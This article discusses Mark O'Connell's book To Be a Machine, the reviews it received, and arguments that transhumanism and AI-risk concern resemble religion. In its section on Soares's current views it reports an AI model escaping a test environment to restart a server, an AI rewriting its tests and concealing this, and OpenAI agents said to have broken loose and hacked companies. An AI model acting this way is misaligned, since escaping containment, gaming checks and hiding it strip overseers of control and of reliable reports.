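# Mark O'Connell's To Be a Machine and the comparison of transhumanism and AI risk with religion

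## The book, the people it portrays and its reception

*To Be a Machine* is a non-fiction book by the Irish journalist Mark O'Connell about transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Granta published it in Britain and Doubleday in the United States, both in 2017. Most of the people O'Connell meets hope to live for centuries, or for ever. One long chapter covers researchers, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worry instead that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. O'Connell sees similarities to religion in both groups.

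O'Connell came to the subject as a literary critic. He grew up in Kilkenny, wrote a doctorate on the novelist John Banville at Trinity College Dublin, and wrote about books for the online magazines Slate and The Millions. In a 2017 interview with The Millions, *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg*, he admitted that his lack of a scientific background had tormented him for a while, because he could feel that a claim was mad but could not take apart the argument for it. He eventually decided that a literary sensibility might be what the topic needed, though he conceded that this sounded a little self-serving. He also said that he had wanted the transhumanists to win him over, but that they never quite did.

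O'Connell's interest in transhumanism went back about ten years, to a short piece for a small Dublin magazine that he dismissed as frivolous in The Ringer's *Mark O'Connell's Journey Among the Immortalists*. It became an obsession around the time his son was born. In the opening chapter, which appears on Barnes & Noble's page for *To Be a Machine*, he sits in a Dublin maternity ward reading a newspaper full of reports of massacres and thinks that there ought to be a better system. His wife later tells him she is not sure she would have had the boy if she had known how much she would love him. O'Connell says he is not a transhumanist, but he has "a basic sympathy" with the movement's premise that human existence as we receive it is "a suboptimal system".

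O'Connell first learned about transhumanism's ideas from "A Letter to Mother Nature", by the philosopher Max More. More thanks Mother Nature for her work so far, complains of disease, death and poor impulse control, and proposes seven amendments to "the human constitution". Humans would end ageing, sharpen their senses and thinking, choose their own bodily form, and no longer confine themselves to carbon-based biology. O'Connell therefore defines transhumanism as a liberation movement that seeks emancipation from biology. He adds that one could also describe the same outcome as final enslavement to technology, and says he will keep both descriptions in mind.

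The rest of the book is a series of visits, mostly in the United States. O'Connell asks each person what they believe and usually how they came to believe it. O'Reilly, in a review also titled *To Be a Machine*, noticed how consistently O'Connell goes back to his subjects' childhood and formative years.

### Cryonics

More runs the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, near Phoenix, Arizona. Alcor practises cryonics, the preservation of a body or head at very low temperature after death in the hope that the person can later be revived. Preserving a whole body costs $200,000 and a head alone $80,000, and customers usually pay by making Alcor the beneficiary of a life-insurance policy. Staff call the heads "cephalons", a word from zoology. Dillon's (2017) review gives the number of "patients" in the book as 117; Undark (2017) reported 149 in March 2017.

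Ice crystals would damage the tissue, so Alcor's technicians vitrify it, turning it into something More likens to a block of resin. They must work quickly because the brain deteriorates after death. Customers who choose the cheaper option expect that future doctors will supply a new body or copy the contents of the brain into a computer. More presents this as an extension of emergency medicine. He argues that doctors give up on patients whom later doctors could save, so it is sensible to keep those patients stable until then. On this argument, only people who sign up have any chance of revival, though it isn't guaranteed. The argument depends on the procedure preserving whatever makes someone the person they are, and The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality* noted that science had given no sign that revival would ever be possible.

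O'Connell found Alcor's premises disappointing and describes them comically. He told The Irish Times in *Who wants to live forever* that Alcor sits in a business park next to a firm called Big D Floor Covering Supplies, and that nobody there seemed to be doing much work. The lobby reading includes an illustrated children's book called *Death Is Wrong*, according to VICE's *February's Best Books, Gadgets, and VR Systems*. O'Connell also recounts how More, who grew up as Max O'Connor, changed his name. More dropped the surname because, he says, it connoted backwardness, and the new one was to stand for more life, more intelligence and more freedom. O'Connell does not comment on the old name's likeness to his own, though Dillon is sure that he noticed it.

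More's wife, Natasha Vita-More, chairs the transhumanist organisation Humanity Plus. She has designed, on paper, a whole-body prosthesis she calls Primo Posthuman. In her early thirties she had an ectopic pregnancy and lost the child. McFarlane (2017), in *Book Review*, quotes O'Connell's description of her returning again and again to that moment, when she saw the human body as "a feeble and treacherous mechanism". The pregnancy makes it harder to laugh at her remark to O'Connell that she has "no regard for death".

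### Mind uploading and the Singularity

Many of Alcor's customers are counting on mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The research programme for it is called whole brain emulation, and O'Connell's two guides to it are Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene.

Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He and the institute's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had written an influential paper on the technical advances that emulation would require. He told O'Connell that he would like to become an "emotional machine". Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years, and that in its parting statement it mentioned growing administrative resistance from Oxford's philosophy faculty. Koene, a neuroscientist, founded Carboncopies,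 a San Francisco non-profit that promotes the technologies needed for uploading. He calls the goal "substrate independent minds".

The argument is roughly that a mind is a pattern of information processing that the brain happens to carry out. Music stays the same when it is moved from a compact disc to a digital file, and a mind should likewise survive a move to other hardware if the copy is detailed enough. The new hardware would also be much faster. According to O'Connell's book, neurons fire about 200 times a second while transistors switch billions of times, and nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. This speed is a large part of the attraction for Sandberg, since a faster mind could understand more of the universe.

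Mockingbird's *The New Gnosticism of the Transhumanists* (2017) highlights a scene in which O'Connell, over beers with Koene, kept wondering what an uploaded self would be. Koene compared it to kayaking. He said that a skilled kayaker feels the boat as part of his own body, and that people already experience the world through so many tools that an upload might not find its new housing a great shock. The comparison helps with the worry about adjusting to a strange body, but does much less to answer whether the upload would be the same person.

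O'Connell also reports doubts about the premise. One neuroscientist told him that a brain is more like a flock of birds or a school of fish than a laptop. O'Connell cites the computer scientist John Daugman's observation that people have always described themselves in terms of the leading technology of their day, from waterworks to clockwork to the steam engine, which gives some reason to distrust the current comparison with software. He also finds the uploaders' position paradoxical, because they are strict materialists, for whom the mind arises from physical processes in the brain, yet they talk as if mind and matter could be separated. In the Dublin Review of Books' *Thinking Machines* (2017), Matthew Parkinson-Bennett took this further, arguing that experience constantly reorganises the brain, so a copy made today might differ from one made next year. An uploader can reply that a program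 is physical too, and that a copy need only match the brain at the moment of copying. In principle, this answers the charge of paradox fairly well, but it leaves open whether the copy is the person or merely someone very like them.

Many transhumanists see uploading as part of the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. In some versions, humans also merge with machines. The Singularity's best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and director of engineering at Google, who expects it in 2045. According to Smith (2017), in *Will I make it to 2045 and become immortal?*, Kurzweil expects people who merge with machines to think far better than any human can now and to live as long as they like. Kurzweil did not agree to an interview, so O'Connell based his portrayal on Kurzweil's writings.

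### Robots and implants

If a person is a kind of program, the body is a device, an idea O'Connell explored at a robotics contest. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had challenged teams to build robots that could help emergency workers. The robots had to get out of vehicles, open doors, climb stairs and cross rubble, and they kept falling over. O'Connell laughed at the falls as he would have laughed at a clumsy person. He thought this was because the robots, in failing like humans, reflected a sense in which humans are "themselves mere machines". In an exhibition nearby, an attendant told him how hard it was to solve "the problem of hugging". This illustrates what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, that the skills of a toddler are among the hardest to give a machine. O'Connell enjoyed the day but found it more disturbing afterwards, when he thought about what the American military might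 want such machines for.

The people at Grindhouse Wetware, outside Pittsburgh, would rather start merging with machines now. They are "grinders", or practical transhumanists, who have electronic devices implanted under their skin, including some that open doors. Tim Cannon, their leading figure, once had a device about the size of a mobile phone in his forearm. It took his temperature and sent the reading to his laptop, which turned up the heating when he was cold. O'Connell asked his interviewer at The Irish Times whether it might be easier to get up and turn on the heating. A body-modification artist implanted the device because no licensed surgeon would.

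Cannon wants to explore the universe for all eternity, and he is sure he cannot do it in the body he has. He compared himself to a transgender person who feels trapped in the wrong body, except that to him "all bodies are the wrong body". O'Connell objected that his love for his son was physical, bound up with the boy's smallness and the feel of his shoulders. Cannon, a father himself, said he knew the feeling but was not attached to any part of his body. Cannon had been an alcoholic and had tried to kill himself. O'Connell tells this history alongside Cannon's theory, and a reader can see how a man who could not control his impulses might come to think of people as badly designed machines.

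### Ageing

Aubrey de Grey, an English biomedical gerontologist, wants to keep the body and repair it. He regards ageing as a curable disease and has said that the first person who will live to 1,000 is already alive. His non-profit, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, has received money from the investor Peter Thiel.

De Grey's best-known idea is "longevity escape velocity". Suppose that a woman of sixty can expect to live another 25 years. If medical research adds more than one year to her life expectancy over the next year, she will then have more than 25 years left. As long as research keeps up that pace, her remaining life expectancy will keep growing. The idea is attractive because nobody needs to cure ageing outright in her lifetime, but it is difficult to achieve because the gains must reach people who are already old and must continue year after year. Even then she would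 not be immortal, because, as Parkinson-Bennett points out, someone who never ages will sooner or later die by accident or violence. O'Connell told The Ringer that he had never met a salesman as gifted as de Grey who believed so completely in what he was selling.

Laura Deming reached a similar view as a child, when she realised that her grandmother could no longer play with her. It struck her that nobody regarded her grandmother's condition as an illness, or even as something wrong. She studied with the biologist Cynthia Kenyon in San Francisco, according to Scaruffi, enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at fourteen, and later founded the Longevity Fund, which invests in research on ageing. Her belief is perhaps the easiest in the book to share, since most people who have watched a grandparent decline have felt some of it.

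### The campaign bus

The longest chapter follows Zoltan Istvan, who ran for president in 2016 as the Transhumanist Party's candidate and toured the country in the Immortality Bus, a camper van made to look like a coffin. Istvan, who had once nearly stepped on a half-buried land mine in Vietnam, argues that death is the greatest humanitarian disaster and calculates how many lives ending it would save. He calls a society that declines to fund research against death "deathist". On the road, O'Connell put the deathist case to him, asking whether death gives life its meaning. O'Connell also suggested in the book that dying of old age might be the ultimate First World problem.

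Istvan suggested implanting microchips in Syrian refugees to track them. He also thought that Los Angeles should spend its wheelchair-access money on robotic exoskeletons instead, and did not seem to understand why disabled people took offence. O'Connell said that he liked Istvan "against my better judgment". Istvan's companion on the bus, Roen Horn, ate little, drank no alcohol and was saving himself for sex with robots. Horn still lived with his parents when the book came out, and ran the Eternal Life Fan Club.

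### Reception

On 30 April 2018 the book won the £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for writing on health and medicine, from a shortlist of six. Edmund de Waal, the artist and writer who chaired the judges, called it "passionate, entertaining and cogent" and predicted that it would "start conversations and deepen debates", as The Irish Times reported in *Mark O'Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for 'To Be a Machine'* (2018). It had already been shortlisted for the Baillie Gifford Prize and the Royal Society's science book prize. The theatre company Dead Centre adapted it for the 2020 Dublin Theatre Festival as *To Be a Machine (Version 1.0)*, with Jack Gleeson as O'Connell, and performed it online because of the pandemic.

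Almost all reviewers liked the prose. The reviewer for *The Stinging Fly*, an Irish literary magazine, considered O'Connell the best non-fiction writer in Ireland and was at first disappointed that the book was fairly conventional reportage, but was won over by its sentences and its empathy. Jonathan Beckman, in *The Great Hard Drive in the Sky*, thought O'Connell excelled at portraying people vividly and fairly.

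Nicole Clark, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, disagreed that the book was fair. She admired the robot chapter, but wrote that the people O'Connell profiles "read like caricatures" and that he had "rendered all transhumanists as extremists". She also thought this politically careless, because a movement that readers find merely silly can promote policies harmful to disabled people without attracting much notice. Olga Rachello took nearly the opposite view in her New Atlantis review, *Lives of the Immortalists*. She thought the book's strength was that it ties the hope of escaping human limits to an "intensely personal reckoning" with them, citing Vita-More's pregnancy, Cannon's alcoholism, Deming's grandmother and Istvan's land mine.

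Rachello is more convincing than Clark on the individual portraits. A caricature would leave out these histories because they complicate the joke. Clark herself counts the passage about the grandmother among O'Connell's most revealing. She also confuses two people in one of her examples of absurdity, saying that Istvan was waiting for the sex robots when it was Horn. Her mistake fits McFarlane's milder complaint that O'Connell sometimes introduces so many eccentrics at once that the reader feels like a stranger at a party, trying to memorise names.

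The charge about extremists is harder to dismiss. O'Connell told The Ringer that the grinders are an anomaly with little connection to the wider movement, yet some of the book's most memorable pages are about them. He does meet people with more modest aims, such as Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist who built an exoskeleton controlled by brain activity, but they are not the ones reviewers remember. Istvan was thrilled with his portrait and Horn was "fine with it", but that is weak evidence against the charge because both men wanted publicity.

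Beckman's one reservation was that too many chapters follow the same formula. O'Connell goes to a conference, questions a man with strange beliefs, has a small epiphany, decides that the man really is odd, and takes comfort in his baby son. The order matters more than Beckman allows, because ending with the baby repeatedly lets O'Connell's feelings for his son settle the argument. Hope Reese, in Undark, wanted O'Connell to spend less time on why people had reached their conclusions and more on whether the conclusions had any merit. Her criticism seems right, because Vita-More's loss helps to explain why she wants a different body but has no bearing on whether anyone could build one.

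Reese was less convincing when she called the chapters on artificial intelligence "somewhat confusing detours" and supposed that Bostrom, by then famous for his warnings about AI, would keep his distance from transhumanism. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community. Ough writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early excitement about AI later turned to terror, had also been a member. People who hoped machines would save them had been talking since the 1990s with people who feared being killed by them, and some people had belonged to both groups.

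## How O'Connell reads transhumanism and AI risk as religion

O'Connell thinks transhumanists and people worried about AI risk both tell an old story, in which a fallen species will soon be redeemed or come to an end. In the book's opening pages, which appear in BBC Science Focus' *What does it mean to be a machine?*, he moves from Gilgamesh's search for a cure for death to the Fall, the Christian account of how humans lost paradise through sin. He calls the Fall "a fatal error, a system crash". Religion, he says, grew out of the feeling that we were not supposed to be weak, ashamed and mortal. He describes science as religion's "estranged half sibling", a response to the same feeling.

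O'Connell told Caspar Henderson, in an interview for *The best books on Transhumanism*, that transhumanism is not a religion because it has no formal worship or required dogma, though one could perhaps count a future AI as its god. But he thinks the same fear of death lies behind both transhumanism and religion. The Russian cosmists give this some support. One of them, a librarian named Nikolai Fyodorov who died in 1903, wanted to raise the dead by scientific means and create a biblical paradise on earth, as Gabrielle Bellot recounts in Literary Hub. O'Connell read a great deal about the cosmists before cutting them from the book, and he doubted that today's transhumanists had got their ideas from them. If he is right, two groups with very different technology arrived at much the same hope independently.

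The theologian Ted Peters went further in *Panel with Byron Belitsos, Jason Xu, and Ted Peters*, counting transhumanism among the secular movements in which "discarded religious beliefs come back in a disguised, scientized form". Peters has to show that the beliefs came from religion, whereas O'Connell only has to show that people keep wanting the same things.

The reviewer for The Humanist agreed with O'Connell's reading of transhumanism as a religion but found it stale. People have called transhumanism a religion since it began, the reviewer wrote, and many transhumanists take the comparison for granted. The comparison is therefore interesting for how closely particular beliefs match, and the reviewer thought O'Connell came closest to the truth when he compared transhumanism to Gnosticism.

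### Gnosticism and the body

The Gnostics belonged to early religious movements that saw the material body as a prison for the spirit. O'Connell describes them as Christian heretics who believed that an evil lesser god, the demiurge, had made the physical world. In a passage that Mockingbird quotes, he borrows a line from the political philosopher John Gray: "Gnosticism is the faith of people who believe themselves to be machines."

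Some of the people in the book closely resemble Gnostics. Cannon thinks every body is the wrong body, and Koene wants to get minds out of flesh. Mockingbird's reviewer adds that the Gnostics expected knowledge to set them free, much as uploaders expect to escape the body once they know enough about the brain. Gnosticism is a better match than Christianity in general. Dillon thought the transhumanists' discontent with the body recalled Christianity's "contempt for incarnation", but mainstream Christians believe that God took on a human body and that the dead will get their bodies back.

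Other people in the book fit the comparison badly. De Grey wants to keep and repair his body. More thanks Mother Nature before he complains to her, and a Gnostic would be unlikely to thank the demiurge. Bellot has doubts about the comparison even for the uploaders. She sees something Gnostic in their rejection of the flesh but does not think that mapping a brain commits anyone to dualism, the view that mind and body are separate kinds of thing. She seems to be right, since an uploaded mind, unlike a Gnostic spirit, would still need something physical to run on.

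Rachello wrote in The New Atlantis that religion and transhumanism both begin with dissatisfaction at human frailty, but that religious believers look for a way out beyond nature, while transhumanists hope to escape nature and still remain in it, in a different form. The clearest example is Kurzweil, who wants intelligence to spread through all the matter in the universe. In a passage that the Dublin Review of Books quotes, O'Connell describes this as redeeming the universe from "its incalculable stupidity". This is nearly the opposite of what the Gnostics wanted, which was to leave the material world.

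### The Singularity and the Rapture

Kurzweil's vision has more in common with eschatology, religious teaching about the end of the world and the final fate of humanity. The closest Christian parallel is the Rapture, in which some Protestants believe Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. "The Rapture of the nerds" was a familiar way to mock the Singularity well before O'Connell wrote about it. He told Henderson that he could read Kurzweil only as religious mysticism.

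A good deal supports O'Connell's comparison. Kurzweil gives 2045 as the date after which human existence as we know it ends and people enter what O'Connell calls a "heavenly situation". Kurzweil also plans to resurrect his dead father by gathering enough data about him to reconstruct his personality. Parkinson-Bennett, in the Dublin Review of Books, compares transhumanists to millenarians, who believe in a coming upheaval after which a transformed and perfected world begins. He notes that millenarians have usually been confident that they would live to see it, and so are transhumanists. This parallel is probably the most awkward one for Kurzweil's followers, because it suggests that they may be choosing the date to suit themselves.

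Still, O'Connell concedes that Kurzweil has a fairly impressive record of predicting technological change, and anyone alive in 2045 will be able to check this prediction too. McFarlane describes transhumanists as hoping for "a kind of eschatological rapture", but one that, unlike the Christian Rapture, humans bring about through their own science.

Clark admired the comparison with the Rapture but objected to O'Connell's heavy-handedness about religion elsewhere. In her Los Angeles Review of Books review, she wrote that transhumanism and religion had only the promise of immortality in common. She saw a stronger parallel in how both ask people to put their faith in something unproven. This parallel is too broad to be very useful, since anyone who works on a new drug has some faith in something unproven. She also calls longevity escape velocity, her own example, an illogical syllogism, but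 its arithmetic is sound. De Grey lacks evidence that research will move fast enough. O'Connell was more careful. He told The Millions that nothing he heard was completely illogical, even though the end result always struck him as insane.

### Cryonics as a wager on resurrection

At Alcor, O'Connell thought of limbo, the place in Catholic tradition for souls that are neither in heaven nor suffering in hell. He describes the patients as "detained in some liminal stasis between this world and whatever follows it". He also calls cryonics a "Hail Mary pass", an American football term for a long, desperate throw. Some of the families sound like believers in an afterlife. According to The New Republic, Alcor's youngest patient is a two-year-old girl who died of brain cancer. Her parents intend to be preserved too, and in its published summary of her case, Alcor looks forward to her waking among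 familiar faces.

More's argument that only those who sign up have any chance of revival resembles Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as a believer, however unlikely it is that God exists, because a believer gives up little and might gain an infinite reward.

People who sign up for cryonics can't use that step, because a revived person would still die eventually, so the reward is finite and the odds matter. For someone who values a second life at $8 million, paying Alcor $80,000 to preserve their head is a good bet only if the chance of revival is better than one in a hundred, and nobody knows whether it is. O'Connell is right that cryonics customers are betting on a resurrection, but it is an ordinary bet, and better evidence about the state of preserved brains could make it look much better or much worse.

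### Terasem

One group in the book, Terasem, is openly religious and calls itself a "transreligion". O'Connell met one of its members, Jason Xu, at a conference on transhumanism and religion. Beckman describes Xu as the founder, but Terasem names Bina and Martine Rothblatt, who were inspired by Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels. Terasem's four tenets are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Clark quotes a line from the group's "bible" advising followers never to say goodbye to dead loved ones, because they will meet again in cyberspace.

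In his talk *Daily Transhumanist Spirituality*, Xu explained how he came to join. He envied Christians their hymns, which could sum up a whole belief system in a few lines. For a while he attended Christian, Muslim and Hare Krishna services and privately interpreted everything as being about mind uploading. After he found Terasem, he spent seven months with it in Florida, and he led monthly gatherings with yoga, music and readings from its scripture. He expects AI and uploading to provide "a future form of salvation".

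Xu's story is strong evidence for O'Connell's reading, but it also counts against it. Xu went to other people's temples because the transhumanists he could find offered little more than a yearly conference. If the movement had already served as a religion, he would not have had to look so hard. Terasem does not seem to have served that purpose for many others either, since Beckman reports that Xu could attract a congregation only by offering free pizza.

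### Soares and the "default path"

O'Connell describes himself as a pessimist, and he found it easier to imagine machines destroying us than redeeming us. He therefore came to AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, with some sympathy. He adapted his chapter on it for Slate as *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*. After recounting warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and other famous people, he visits the bare Berkeley office of Nate Soares, who had left Google the year before and just become executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

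Soares talked first about the benefits of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He tapped what O'Connell calls his "monkish skull" and said that for now a person could only run on meat. A superintelligence, he said, would take over all further science and invention, and might solve in hours problems that had troubled scientists for centuries. O'Connell says that listening to this was like imagining a God who had long ago abandoned his creation and was now returning as software.

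But Soares did not expect to see any of it. He thought a superintelligence would probably treat people as raw material, and that he and everyone else would die that way. He said companies were spending billions of dollars on building AI, while fewer than ten people in the world worked full-time on making it safe, four of them in his building. (This was in the mid-2010s, and the field has grown a great deal since.) He was somewhat optimistic that AI researchers would recognize the danger as their machines improved, but thought that without people like him pushing them, "the default path is surely doom".

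O'Connell kept thinking about the phrase "default path." He assumed that it came from programming, and later learned that it refers to the list of directories in which an operating system looks for a program to run. To him, the phrase implied a view of reality in which the world is a system of commands and its destruction or salvation follows from strict logic. He decided that this was exactly the apocalypse a computer programmer would imagine.

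O'Connell infers a lot from two words, and he has probably misread them. In ordinary English, the default is what happens if nobody does anything to change it. Soares had just said "without people like us pushing this agenda", so he almost certainly meant where things were heading if nobody intervened. The computing sense, a list of directories, makes no sense as a description of doom. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) uses the word in the ordinary way when it describes loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. Soares may well have picked up the word from programming, but we can infer little from that about how he thinks the world works. His hope that researchers would come round is a prediction about people changing their minds, which is hard to reconcile with the view O'Connell attributes to him.

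### Russell, Midas and the cure for cancer

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, gave O'Connell a much plainer account of the danger. At the start of their meeting, he had O'Connell read a 1960 passage by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener imagines a machine that acts too fast for us to interrupt, and warns that people must make sure before starting it that the goal they have given it is the one they "really desire".

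Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Midas presumably wanted to be able to make gold when he chose, but his wish left him unable to stop, and he lost his food, his drink and his child.

The chapter's other example is a powerful AI told to eliminate cancer. Suppose the AI scores every plan solely by how much cancer is left at the end. Curing everyone and killing every creature that could develop cancer would both get a perfect score, so the AI would pick whichever is quicker or more certain to work, and that may well mean killing them. The person who gave the instruction wanted the patients to live but did not say so, because no human would have needed telling. A weak machine given the same instruction would do little harm because it could not carry out the lethal plan.

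This argument is not about salvation, and someone who thinks that uploading is nonsense and that no paradise is coming can accept every step. Russell placed the fault with people who fail to say what they want, and insisted that he was not talking about machines that rebel and form their own goals. The argument does assume that engineers can build something so powerful, that it will follow its instructions to the letter, and that nobody will be able to step in. A machine clever enough to kill everyone would probably understand what we meant, as a critic might object, but it could understand what we want without acting on it.

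O'Connell doesn't address any of these assumptions. He does remark that the researchers' complaints about sensational press coverage carried little weight, because it is hard to exaggerate the destruction of the whole human race. That is true, and it helps explain why the subject sounds religious to him, but it concerns the conclusion and doesn't answer Wiener's reasoning.

### O'Connell's two verdicts

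After hearing both men, O'Connell could not make up his mind. At times the idea seemed to him a heroic fantasy in which programmers hold the fate of the species in their hands. He called it "a ludicrous binary eschatology", in which bad code would destroy us and good code would save us. At other times he suspected that he was the deluded one and that Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right". Even then he did not find the idea quite plausible, but it felt mythologically right to him, because humans have always built ingenious devices and destroyed things.

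O'Connell sometimes distrusts Soares because his story flatters programmers, and sometimes believes him because it resembles older stories about human folly. Neither reason is evidence about what a machine will do. O'Connell might not mind this criticism, since he told Henderson that he was never mainly interested in whether transhumanism was the future or a delusion. He saw it as an "extreme metaphor", a term he took from the novelist J. G. Ballard, for the fear of death and for where capitalism seems to be going. That is a reasonable way to write about a culture, but it doesn't establish whether Soares is right.

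O'Connell's dislike of the promised paradise also distracts him from the risk. He told Vice that some people expect AI to wipe us out if we fail to contain it and to give us a disembodied utopia if we succeed, and he accepted that these beliefs are consistent. But the utopia struck him as so hellish that he never got round to worrying about the worst case. A reader can share his horror of living as a disembodied intelligence and still want to know how likely the worst case is.

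### What Soares argues now

Soares is now MIRI's president, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares was slightly more cautious, calling this the most likely outcome.

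Soares argues that engineers grow modern AI rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. They run a process that adjusts trillions of numbers until the system performs well, so when it misbehaves there is no faulty line to find. He also argues that training on hard problems teaches a system not to give up, and cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's model o1. The testers told o1 to steal files from several servers but forgot to switch one of them on. o1 found a way out of the test environment, started that server and retrieved the file from it.

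Soares expects such systems to end up pursuing things only loosely related to their training, much as evolution gave humans appetites that once kept them fed and now lead them to ice cream. He thinks this problem will arrive before the better-known one, in which a machine follows its instructions too literally and, told to make paperclips, turns everything into paperclips. He cites users who caught an AI rewriting the tests of its work to make them easier to pass. When they told it to stop, it apologised, then did it again and hid what it had done.

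O'Connell's phrase about good and bad code does not fit Soares's argument, because on Soares's account nobody writes the part of an AI that matters. "Binary" does not fit either, because the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional. People could prevent the outcome by deciding not to build the AI, whereas believers have no way to prevent the Last Judgement.

Those who favour the religious reading can still find support in how Soares lives. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 copies, much as missionaries give away Bibles. They also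 reported that AI agents at OpenAI had broken loose in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. This is far from human extinction, but it is the sort of behaviour one would expect from Soares's argument about unintended goals.

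## What others conclude from the resemblance between AI risk and religion

O'Connell saw a resemblance to religion but never decided whether it made Soares less likely to be right. Other writers who have seen much the same resemblance draw firmer but conflicting conclusions. Some think it is a good reason to ignore the warnings about AI. Scholars of religion mostly treat it as a fact about culture that doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the danger is real but complains that some of the people warning about it sound religious. Some of those people reply that this is name-calling.

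### A reason to dismiss the warnings

Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same six-stage plot in most millenarian stories and in the story people tell about AI.

| Stage | In millenarian stories | In the story about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are disillusioned with a bad world | Bodies are imperfect and heredity threatens human intelligence |
| Prophecy | Someone warns of a cataclysm or a coming | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
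| Tribulation | Famine, war or collapse leaves only the worthy | AI takes people's jobs and upends society |
| Existential risk | Humanity may not survive | A superintelligence may not share human values |
| Intervention | A god, or a last-minute discovery, saves humanity | A researcher works out how to make AI share human values |
| Utopia | A perfected world begins | AI brings abundance, and people live on as digital minds |

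Thelot concludes that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings, which mainly reveal ancient, repressed anxieties. Thelot states this near the start of the essay and does little to defend it. Much of the rest is about who would get into the digital paradise, given that the people designing it are mostly Western men and that facial recognition already misidentifies black and brown faces. That worry is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

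The match is also looser than it looks in the table. The prophecy is a warning in the religious column but a promise in the AI column. People like Kurzweil promise escape from the body, while the fear comes from people like Soares. Thelot writes that in both stories the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise", but on Soares's account it would leave nobody alive, so no paradise could follow. Thelot's secular example of the later stages is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. An astronomer who had found a real asteroid would fit those stages very well, and governments would be foolish to ignore the warning.

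Marc Andreessen (2023) was much ruder in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called AI risk an apocalypse cult. To support this, he copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and added the AI equivalents in brackets. In his version, the dramatic events that believers think could change the world are bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres, and the purified world that follows also consists of bans on AI. His bracket for what believers expect to happen covers most of the possibilities: "AI utopia, dystopia, and/or end of the world".

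Andreessen adds that California has produced thousands of cults, from Heaven's Gate to the Manson Family, and that everyone in the Bay Area can see that AI risk has become another. His evidence of cultish behaviour is mostly links, including one to a personal account of time spent around MIRI. Such accounts may well be accurate, but they describe how a group of people in Berkeley treated one another.

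Andreessen also argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that it cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive. If he were right, that would be a good reason to dismiss the warnings even if no cult existed. But a system can do harmful things that nobody asked for without being alive, as the OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 showed. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay page by page, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still objected that shouting about cults does not answer the question. Jacobs overlooks the argument about code, which is slightly unfair, but he is right about the cult charge.

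Andreessen tells readers to discount what AI safety researchers say because it is their job to be pessimistic. By that standard, readers should also discount what he says, because strict regulation could cost him a lot of money. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in, according to *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023).

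### A fact about culture

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, started making the comparison long before most people had heard of AI risk. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular books on robotics. In both, people feel alienated from the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. His main examples were Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both expected people to upload their minds and to bring back the dead as simulations.

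Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traced the spread of these ideas. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. A committee of the US Congress had discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report, and Google had helped fund Kurzweil's Singularity University. Geraci argued that the public should be able to debate the religious side of these ideas because they influence policy and research funding, whether or not the predictions are accurate. Thelot, who cites an earlier paper by Geraci, draws almost the opposite lesson and wants policymakers to worry less about ideas that resemble religious ones.

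Geraci sounds more neutral than he is. He calls this strand of transhumanism an "authentic fake", the historian David Chidester's term for fraudulent practices that still give people what a religion does, such as a community and a sense of meaning. That term is hard to reconcile with leaving open whether the practices will deliver what they promise. Geraci also claims that belief in mind uploading results from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals to welcome the first factory robots. The contrast suggests that religion affects how people receive robots, but it is weaker evidence that Christianity gave anyone the idea of uploading. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted uploading by studying ancient Christianity.

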